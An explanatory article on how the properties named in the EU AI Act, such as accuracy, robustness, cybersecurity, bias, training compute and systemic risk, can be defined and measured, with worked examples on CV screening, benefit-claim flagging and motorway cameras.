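# Measuring the properties named in AI regulation: accuracy, robustness, bias, compute, capability and systemic risk

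## What the laws ask to be measured

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties to properties of the technology that have everyday names, such as accuracy, robustness, bias, capability and risk. A company that sells hiring software in the European Union will have to make it accurate, and a company that trains one of the most advanced language models must already test it for risks to society. Enforcing such a duty requires measuring the property, which takes a definition, a test and usually a pass mark, but the laws supply few of these.

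The main example is the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which the European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act works much like EU law on lifts or medical devices. A provider, the company or body that develops a product and markets it under its own name, must meet a set of requirements before selling it. A deployer, the organisation that uses the product in its work, has separate duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the old and new wording of each article.

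### Systems and models

*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, says that the EU regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems, but it does not define AI models in general.

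*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system built around a trained network, which is the model. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, usually contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, according to the European Commission, so the rules for models and systems can both apply to it.

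The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not always clear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found about twice as many definitions of systems as of models, and many of the model definitions explained a model only by its relation to a system. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

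The distinction between model and system matters for measurement because a test result applies only to what was tested. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request because a filter in the interface blocks it. That result describes the system. The model might comply without the filter, so a company that licenses the bare model learns little from the chatbot's good score. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case that raised the same problem. The court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material but did not blame the underlying model, since other parts of the system had led it to produce the material.

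### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The duties on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data fall on high-risk AI systems, and a system can become high-risk by two routes.

Article 6(1) sets out one route to high-risk status, based on product law. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU product legislation, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and if that legislation requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed this route. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment also moved most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope to the separate law on machines.

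The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that filters job applications. A provider can have its system exempted by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal traits or behaviour, as a tool that ranks applicants normally would.

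General-purpose models come in two tiers. Every provider of such a model must document how it built and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers in that tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

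A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, exceeds a set threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider whose model qualifies on capabilities has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

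The Act therefore uses measurement differently for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A hiring tool is high-risk because of its purpose, however well it performs, and testing then shows whether it meets the requirements. For a general-purpose model, a measurement can determine whether the heavier duties apply.

### The named properties

The table sets out what the Act supplies for each property.

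| Property | Where | Definition | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15(1)–(3) | None | None; the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods | None: an "appropriate level" |
| Robustness | Article 15(1), (2) and (4) | A description only: resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | No test; backup and fail-safe plans are examples of how to achieve it | None: "as resilient as possible" |
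| Cybersecurity | Article 15(1) and (5); Article 55 for models with systemic risk | A description only: resilience to outsiders who try to alter use, outputs or performance | No test; a list of attacks to guard against, such as tampering with training data | None: "appropriate" for systems, "adequate" for models |
| Bias in data | Article 10(2)–(3) | None; the Act picks out biases by their likely effects on safety, fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination | A duty to examine the data and to correct bias, with no set test | None: data "sufficiently representative" |
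| High-impact capabilities | Articles 3(64) and 51; Annex XIII | Yes: capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models | Unnamed "indicators and benchmarks"; seven criteria for designation by the Commission | None for capability; the Act presumes a high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| Training compute | Articles 3(67) and 51(2); Annex XIII | Partly: the Act defines a floating-point operation, the unit of the count | None in the Act; the Commission may lay down how to calculate it | Yes: more than 10^25 operations |
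| Systemic risk | Articles 3(65) and 55 | Yes: a large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities | Model evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools", including adversarial testing; none named | None |

Of the six properties, only training compute has a unit and a threshold, and it serves mainly as a proxy for capabilities. Systemic risk is defined by high-impact capabilities, which are in turn defined by what the most advanced models can do at the time, so the standard changes whenever a developer releases a stronger model.

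The missing numbers are partly deliberate. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, trace them to the general approach of EU product law, in which legislation sets the required result and leaves the technical detail to standards so that the law doesn't become outdated as technology changes. But this works only if companies and authorities can judge compliance from the law's wording before standards exist, and the researchers doubt that "an appropriate level of accuracy" is precise enough for that. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness, similarly criticises Article 15 as a whole for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds.

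Providers of high-risk systems still need numbers. Article 9(8) requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider must therefore set a pass mark before the test, but the Act lets the provider choose the figure.

### From a legal word to a verdict

Finding that a product complies with a requirement such as "accurate" takes six things: the property, a working definition of it, a metric (a rule that turns test results into a number), a threshold, test evidence, and someone who checks it. Social scientists have long worked through the early steps to measure contested ideas such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from that work for evaluating generative AI: a broad concept, an explicit definition, the instruments that produce measurements, and the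 measurements themselves. They want to keep arguments about the definition separate from arguments about the instrument, because people who cannot judge a scoring script may still have much to say about what it should score.

An invented CV-screening tool can show the whole chain. It reads job applications and marks each one "invite" or "reject".

In Article 15 of the AI Act, "accuracy" has a broader meaning than in machine learning, where it is the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission, in its request for technical standards, explains accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) similarly treats accuracy as close to "performance", which the Act defines as the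 ability to achieve the intended purpose.

So the provider needs a working definition of that purpose. The tool should pick out applicants worth interviewing, and the provider must decide what that means and who judges it. One possible definition is "would do the job well after a year". This is close to what employers want but very hard to test, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The provider settles for a definition that is easier to test, under which an applicant is suitable if two experienced recruiters, reading the full application, would both offer an interview.

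The provider must also choose a metric. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,000 applications, of which the recruiters would invite 100. The tool invites 120 people, 80 of them suitable. It makes the right decision in 940 cases, so its statistical accuracy is 94%, but a tool that rejected everybody would score 90%. Two other metrics are more informative. Recall, the share of suitable applicants whom the tool invites, is 80%. Precision, the share of invited applicants who are suitable, is 67%. Recall matters most to the applicants, and precision to the employer who pays for the interviews. The provider chooses recall, which gives more weight to wrongly rejecting suitable applicants than to inviting unsuitable ones.

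What recall is "appropriate"? *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automating compliance checks, offers a rule for robustness that a provider could borrow here:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's own technical documentation, the provider also declares the tolerated drop, and the floor comes from an outside source such as a published benchmark or a technical standard. With a claimed recall of 85%, a tolerated drop of 10 points and a floor of 70%, the threshold is 75%. The rule's merit is that an inspector can see every input, but the floor is its weak point. Without a floor, a provider that claims a recall of 65% with the same tolerated drop has to reach only 55%, and in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that would help to set a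 floor for accuracy.

The tool's measured 80% is above the 75% threshold, but it comes from only 100 suitable applicants, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The Act does not define what makes a threshold "probabilistic". The tool passes if the measured value must reach 75%, but fails if the provider must be confident that the true value is at least 75%. The same 80% measured on 400 suitable applicants would give an interval of about 76% to 84% and pass on either reading. Article 10 also requires test data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, so a test on engineers' applications would be poor evidence for a tool sold to hospitals.

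For a hiring tool, the provider itself checks that these requirements are met before sale, and national market surveillance authorities can examine the file later. The provider must also declare the accuracy metrics and the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, where the employer can read them.

Two concepts from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help in judging such a chain. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid if it captures the property it is supposed to measure. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid. The CV tool could easily have this problem. If both recruiters favour applicants who resemble the present staff, they will agree with each other and the recall figure will hold steady from one test to the next, but it will measure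 that resemblance. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators must also re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

### When the duties apply

The Act takes effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its transparency rules since August 2026. As of December 2026, the only duties in force for the properties in the table are those on general-purpose models. These have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can demand documents, gain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of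 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

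The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament briefing gives its adoption date as 29 May, which conflicts with the dates in the Regulation itself, 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision.

The Regulation also clarifies a grace period for products already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. A CV-screening tool that first reaches private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone having to show that it is accurate.

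## Accuracy of high-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the right level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and that the level declared in the instructions for use should not mislead deployers.

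In its 2025 request for technical standards, the European Commission describes "state of the art" as consolidated good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider therefore doesn't have to match the best score in a research paper, but it would struggle to justify a system that performs much worse than established products.

The Act uses "accuracy" broadly to mean the ability to do the job. This is close to the everyday meaning, and statistical accuracy is only one way to measure it. In 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that the draft law relied on accuracy metrics, even though a cancer test can score high on accuracy and still miss many cancers. The council credits the Commission's broader definition with addressing the problem.

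The broader definition of accuracy can also cover more than whether answers are correct. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) argues that providers should measure whichever aspects of performance affect the system's risks. Response time matters in a connected car, where a late answer can cause a crash, but it may not matter when users can wait.

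### Four metrics and a worked example

Many high-risk systems sort cases into two classes. Suppose a public authority receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are ineligible, and uses a system to flag the ineligible ones. The system flags 90% of the ineligible claims and passes 95% of the eligible ones. A confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's decisions with the correct ones, shows the result.

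| | Claim is ineligible | Claim is eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 900 true positives (TP) | 4,950 false positives (FP) | 5,850 |
| System passes it | 100 false negatives (FN) | 94,050 true negatives (TN) | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The standard metrics are ratios of these counts. The formulas below follow ISO/IEC technical specification 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022).

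| Metric | What it measures | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that the system gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 94.95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are ineligible | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.4% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of ineligible claims that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of eligible claims that the system passes | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% |

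A system that flags nobody gets all 99,000 eligible claims right and is 99% accurate. If the law's only requirement were 95% accuracy, the authority could buy this useless system but not the one that finds nine in ten ineligible claims, which is 94.95% accurate. The 94.95% figure also doesn't show that about 85% of the people the second system flags have done nothing wrong.

The same problem arises wherever one class is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well.

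One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the benefits system 92.5% and the system that flags nobody only 50%. CEN's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (prEN 18281), a draft European standard from March 2026, requires users to apply this or a similar correction when the classes in the test data are unbalanced and the imbalance affects the metric. The draft also requires safeguards against undefined results, such as the precision of a system that flags nobody, which is zero divided by zero.

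Many systems also attach a confidence to each answer. A system is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The CEN draft measures the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of that bin's answers that are right, and conf_m their average confidence. Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 90% but only 80% of them are right, while 400 have an average confidence of 60% and 60% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. The evaluator must state the number of bins, since it affects the result.

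Schnurr recommends showing users the uncertainty of each output, because even a very accurate system will produce some uncertain outputs. A benefits officer could then check the uncertain cases more closely. But good calibration alone doesn't show that a system can distinguish eligible claims from ineligible ones. If 99% of claims are eligible, a system that passes every claim with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never finds an ineligible one.

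### How many test cases a declared level needs

A test covers only a sample of the cases that a system will meet, so chance affects the score. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn cases right. With p for the measured accuracy and n for the number of cases, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. The interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%, so a provider that declares "95%" without the margin overstates what the test established.

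The number of cases needed depends on how far the score lies above the declared level. If the provider declares an accuracy of at least 95% and the system scores 96%, about 1,500 cases bring the lower end of the interval up to 95%. If the system scores 95.5%, the provider needs about 6,600, because halving the margin takes roughly four times as many cases.

Rare classes require much larger test samples. Only ineligible claims count towards sensitivity, and a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about ten of them. If the system caught nine of the ten, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within three points takes about 385 ineligible claims, or a random sample of about 38,500 claims. Someone must investigate every claim in the sample, because checking only flagged claims would not reveal the ineligible ones the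 system missed. The provider can reduce this work by adding known ineligible claims from past audits, but these may be the ones that were easiest to catch.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten photographs of the same mole are not independent, so they provide less information than photographs of ten different moles. For more complicated metrics, machine-learning researchers usually use bootstrapping, which involves redrawing many test sets from the available data and measuring how much the score varies.

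Article 15 sets no minimum number of test cases, and the people drafting standards have found it hard to supply one. *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) discusses software that identifies the language of a text. Davenport, who convenes the European working group on these standards, could distinguish English from French with five words, but distinguishing American from British English is much harder. A fixed number of test texts of a fixed length would therefore suit only some pairs of languages. In September 2025 he described the question as an unknown area and invited suggestions.

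### Why test data must match the place of use

The margin of error accounts only for random variation in sampling. If the test data come from the wrong population, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the mismatch. The ISO/IEC specification therefore states that test data should be representative of the system's intended use.

Precision depends especially on how common the flagged class is in the test data. Suppose the provider of the benefits system had tested it in a region where 10% of claims were ineligible. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be 67%, or 95% on a test set where half the claims were ineligible. The authority in the example, where 1% of claims are ineligible, would still get 15%. A declared precision therefore means little unless the provider also states how common the flagged class was in the test.

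Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between places. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that melanoma can look different in different populations, and that images come from different devices. A detector that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients or devices.

Flaws in data collection can also inflate a score. ISO/IEC gives the example of a model that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the model may recognise the person and score well without learning anything about accents. In another example, all the cat pictures are high-resolution and all the dog pictures low-resolution, so a classifier can tell the animals apart by resolution. The specification forbids overlap between training and test samples and the use of information from the test set to tune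 a model's settings.

Article 15 requires consistent performance over the system's life, so one good test before sale isn't enough. The metrics in the CEN draft measure performance at one point in time under set conditions, as stated in the draft. If parliament changes the rules on who may claim a benefit, a system that assesses claims can immediately become less accurate, even though its software hasn't changed. The provider can detect this only by testing the system again on recent cases.

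### Which choices are value judgements

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide an accuracy assessment into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them, and setting the pass mark. They call all four "techno-normative", meaning that each technical decision also involves a judgment about which errors and risks are acceptable. Some of the choices leave more room for such judgments than others.

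Choosing and balancing metrics requires a view on how bad each kind of error is. One method is to multiply the number of errors of one type by a factor, U, that expresses their relative importance. In the benefits example, U is how many times as bad it is to miss an ineligible claim as to flag an eligible one. Compared with flagging nobody, the system avoids 900 misses and causes 4,950 false flags, so it is an improvement only if U is greater than 4,950 / 900, or 5.5.

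Test data cannot determine U. For melanoma, most people would set it high, because a missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to another examination. For benefits, the choice depends largely on what happens after a flag. A U of 5.5 may be reasonable if an officer reads the file the same day, but if the authority stops the payment, a wrong flag can leave a family without income. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any value of U assumes that such different harms can be measured on one scale, which some ethicists reject.

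Combined metrics make this judgement harder to see. The F1 score merges precision and recall into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The benefits system scores 26%, but a reader can't tell from that whether it misses too many claims or flags too many. Reporting precision and recall separately is clearer, but the provider then needs a pass mark for each, and setting a stricter mark for one again gives it priority.

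Measurement is the most technical of the four. Leaked test data and a wrongly calculated interval are mistakes whatever one's values, but deciding whom the test must represent is a value judgement. A developer may want the test set to reflect the population by sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis at once, which takes a very large dataset. With less data, the developer has to choose which combinations to cover properly, and the results for the others will be unreliable. Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used, which exposes some of these gaps.

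Setting the accuracy threshold is the clearest value judgement, since it determines how much error people must accept. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two uses of the same melanoma detector. It should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups, but a lower threshold may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist *Article 15* likewise lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the questions that must be assessed in context and have no yes-or-no answer.

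### Could accuracy be a purely technical matter?

Many engineers would say that how well a system works is a matter of fact once its purpose is clear, and they are partly right. Given a metric, a test set and a pass mark, the system either passes or fails. Some comparisons also don't require weighing harms. A system with higher sensitivity and higher specificity than another on the same cases produces fewer false negatives and fewer false positives.

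Schnurr comes closest to a factual rule for setting the minimum accuracy. In a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators, he proposes that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average human who does the task, or as a conventional technical system if one is in common use and is more accurate than humans. Competing AI systems would raise this minimum only once their accuracy has been established for a reasonable time and is not exceptional, because otherwise a single breakthrough product would make all its competitors unlawful.

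This rule fits the reference to the state of the art in Recital 74 and gives inspectors something to measure, but it works only after someone has chosen the metric. Suppose human caseworkers catch 70% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flag 1% of the eligible ones. Their statistical accuracy is 98.7%, compared with the system's 94.95%. But the system finds 200 more ineligible claims and wrongly flags 3,960 more eligible ones, so whether it meets the human standard again depends on U.

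Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the human standard should be the average professional or the best one, and whether a system must outperform that standard on every metric or only some. Schnurr would allow a less accurate system if its provider can show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks, and would assess systems case by case where nobody knows the right answers or no human has done the task before. The technical view therefore holds for running a test, but not for deciding which errors matter or how many are acceptable.

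### Text and images without a single right answer

The metrics above assume that each case has one correct answer. A translation, a summary or a letter explaining a decision can be right in many ways, so an evaluator has to judge how good it is.

BLEU, a common automatic method for scoring translations, counts how many short word sequences an output shares with one or more human reference translations and gives a score from 0 to 100. Davenport's slides quote rough guidance from ISO/IEC 23282, a draft international standard for language systems. Readers usually don't perceive outputs scoring below 10 as translations, and usually perceive those above 40 as high quality. Scores tend to be lower for languages with many word forms, even when readers find the quality equal.

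An invented example shows how poorly a BLEU score can reflect meaning. Suppose the reference translation is "The applicant is entitled to the benefit from March". The output "The applicant is not entitled to the benefit from March" reverses the decision but scores about 66 out of 100 when BLEU compares sequences of up to four words. "From March on, this person can receive the payments" is a fair translation but scores 0, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Evaluators normally calculate BLEU over a whole dataset, which evens out some of these errors, but a system that regularly inserted a false "not" could still score well.

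The draft Davenport presented requires anyone reporting a BLEU score to state settings such as the number of reference translations, the maximum sequence length, how the software splits text into words, and whether capital letters count. This makes scores easier to compare and reproduce, but it doesn't make BLEU a valid measure of whether a benefits letter is correct.

The draft therefore also covers other methods. DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026), its German edition, was open for public comment from 4 September to 4 November 2026. The published table of contents lists metrics that compare meaning through numerical representations of the text, metrics that are themselves trained models, and procedures for human ratings. It also lists criteria for quality and for errors, and tasks ranging from summaries and question answering to computer code.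 Human raters can spot a reversed decision that BLEU misses, but they cost more and can disagree. Someone again has to decide how serious each error is, such as whether a wrong date is worse than a clumsy sentence, and instruct the raters accordingly.

The CEN draft rejects a universal metric and divides computer-vision tasks into three groups. Tasks in the first group, such as finding pedestrians in a street scene, have a definite reference. The evaluator must still decide when a predicted box matches the true one, typically when their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The second group covers generated images, which have no single correct version. For these, the draft includes the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistical features of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, so it can't show whether any particular image is correct.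 The third group, which includes image captions, requires a comparison of meaning.

The 2022 specification covers only classification. ISO and IEC are preparing a replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, which will also cover systems that predict quantities, group similar cases or recommend items. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a general European accuracy standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*.

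Davenport describes the ideal standard as a simple requirement with a matching test, such as that a seat-belt clip must not open under a stated force. Accuracy standards are unlikely to be this specific. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to set out how providers should choose, measure and document their metrics, but to leave providers, and ultimately the enforcement authorities, to decide how accurate a system has to be.

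## Robustness and cybersecurity

An accuracy test shows how well a system works under the conditions of the test. Article 15 of the AI Act also covers changes in those conditions. It requires high-risk systems to be robust, meaning resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and secure against outsiders who try to alter how they work.

Suppose a motorway operator buys a camera system that spots stopped vehicles and closes the lane behind them. The system is high-risk because it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, which Annex III lists under critical infrastructure. Its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right in normal use. Its robustness is how much of that accuracy it keeps in fog or with a dirty lens or loose cable, and its cybersecurity is how well it keeps working when somebody tries to make it fail.

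Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" to include resistance to deliberate manipulation, but the Act treats manipulation as a matter of cybersecurity. The difference affects what a provider has to prove. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, if a high-risk system also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products, its provider can show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with those rules. The recital does not extend this option to robustness or accuracy.

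### What the wording leaves open

Article 15 sets two standards for robustness. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, which lets a provider weigh cost against risk. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Read literally, this doesn't allow that trade-off, so the motorway system would need a second camera at every site, then a third, as long as each one made it more resilient. A reading that lets providers consider cost is more plausible, because Recital 74 ties the required level to the state of the art, but the article itself doesn't specify which reading is correct.

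It is also unclear which disturbances the robustness requirement covers. Fog, for example, is not an error or a fault, and is hard to describe as an "inconsistency". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* adds "unexpected situations" to the list, which plainly extends robustness to bad weather. Without this addition, the requirement would cover little more than malfunctions. The recital also suggests fail-safe plans that stop a system safely when it operates outside set boundaries.

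Paragraph 1 also requires a system to perform consistently in its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Engineers use "robustness" to mean roughly consistent accuracy under changing conditions, so it is unclear what consistent robustness means. It may mean only that resilience should not decline as the system ages.

The cybersecurity paragraph also has gaps. The European Commission's text of Article 15 calls for "technical and organisational measures" on robustness but mentions only "technical solutions" for cybersecurity, even though organisational measures, such as rules on who may change a system, are an obvious defence. The paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it is doubtful whether it covers an employee with a valid login. It also lists "model flaws" alongside several kinds of attack without defining "flaw".

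Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the provision, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most advanced general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, and for their physical infrastructure. Article 15 protects a system's behaviour, whereas Article 55 also protects the model as an asset. Someone who steals a copy of a model may use it to cause harm, even though the original still works perfectly. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends the protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle.

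Article 55 does not require models to be robust or accurate. The evaluations it requires do address resistance to manipulation, since Recital 114 says they should include adversarial testing by the provider or independent testers. But a model does not breach Article 55 merely by answering the same question differently on different days. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model must make the tool robust under Article 15, often without being able to change the model.

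### Accuracy under changed conditions

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy between normal and changed conditions:

drop = A(normal) − A(changed)

Suppose the provider of the motorway system takes 1,000 clips filmed in clear weather and uses software to add rain, glare, snow and fog to each.

| Condition | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 96% | – |
| Rain | 94% | 2 points |
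| Glare | 92% | 4 points |
| Snow | 91% | 5 points |
| Fog | 75% | 21 points |
| Average of the four disturbances | 88% | 8 points |

Under the threshold rule from *Governance-as-Code*, a claimed accuracy of 96%, a tolerated drop of 10 points and a floor of 80% give a threshold of 86%. The system's average accuracy across weather conditions meets this threshold, but its accuracy in fog does not. The average weights every kind of weather equally, so it is a poor guide to accuracy in places where some kinds are much more common than others, such as a foggy valley or a dry plain.

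The drop in accuracy can mislead if it is reported alone. A system that is right 70% of the time in all weather has no drop, yet it is less accurate than this one is in fog. The provider should therefore report the remaining accuracy as well as the drop.

Apart from sampling error, these figures are a fair estimate of average performance under the four disturbances as simulated by the software. They do not measure performance in hail, and they may not even hold for real fog, which also wets the lens and makes drivers behave differently.

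### Worst cases and certificates

An average over conditions doesn't show whether the system can be relied on for any particular scene. Worst-case accuracy counts a case as correct only if the system gets it right under every allowed change:

worst-case accuracy = (number of cases right under all allowed changes) / (number of cases)

The table above isn't enough to calculate worst-case accuracy. If the clips that fail in rain, glare, snow and clear weather all fail in fog too, worst-case accuracy is 75%. If every failure falls on a different clip, the failure rates add up to 4 + 6 + 8 + 9 + 25 = 52%, and worst-case accuracy is 48%. To calculate the actual figure, the provider needs the results for each clip.

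A computer can check all five versions of each clip. But many sets of allowed changes, such as every possible change of brightness up to some limit, are too large to check completely. Testers then search for changes that cause a mistake. A better search might find mistakes that they missed, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

A certified radius gives a guarantee from the other side. It is a distance r around one input within which a mathematical proof rules out any change in the system's answer. One way to obtain it uses the lead of the winning answer over its nearest rival:

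r = lead / L

where L is a proven limit on how much the lead can shrink for each unit of change in the input. Suppose the system scores "stopped vehicle" 1.2 points above "clear lane" for some image, and L is 4. Then r = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3.

The meaning of a certified radius of 0.3 depends on how distance is measured. A common method is to square the change in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, then add the squares and take the square root. The certificate then covers a change of 0.3 in a single pixel. If all the pixels in a 10,000-pixel image change equally, it covers a change of only 0.3 / √10,000 = 0.003 in each, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A light mist that brightens every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 10, more than thirty times the radius.

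The certificate guarantees that no change to the input within the radius, whether accidental or malicious, will alter the system's answer. No amount of testing can establish this. But the certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. A system that always reports a clear lane has an infinite radius because its answer never changes, yet it is wrong whenever the lane is blocked. Evaluators therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases where the system's answer is right and the radius is at least a chosen size.

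Together, the two approaches give a range for worst-case accuracy. Suppose the system gets 850 of 1,000 images right, and 610 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.3. A search within the same distance finds mistakes on 110 of the 850, which leaves 740. The worst-case accuracy on these images is therefore between 61% and 74%. Better proofs would raise the lower figure, and better searches would reduce the upper one.

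The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in their 24029 series. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove properties such as a certified radius. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Its introduction describes statistical methods as a complement to formal ones, because formal methods can show that performance holds under local variations while statistical methods explore a much wider range of inputs. The series describes methods, so a provider who follows it must still decide which disturbances to test and how much loss of performance to accept.

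### Measuring resistance to attack

The usual measure of cybersecurity is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. In the search above, it was 110 / 850, or about 13%.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker the testers assume, so a low rate may reflect a strong system or a weak attack. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and the budget. Unlike natural disturbances such as fog, attackers also adapt once they learn what the defences are.

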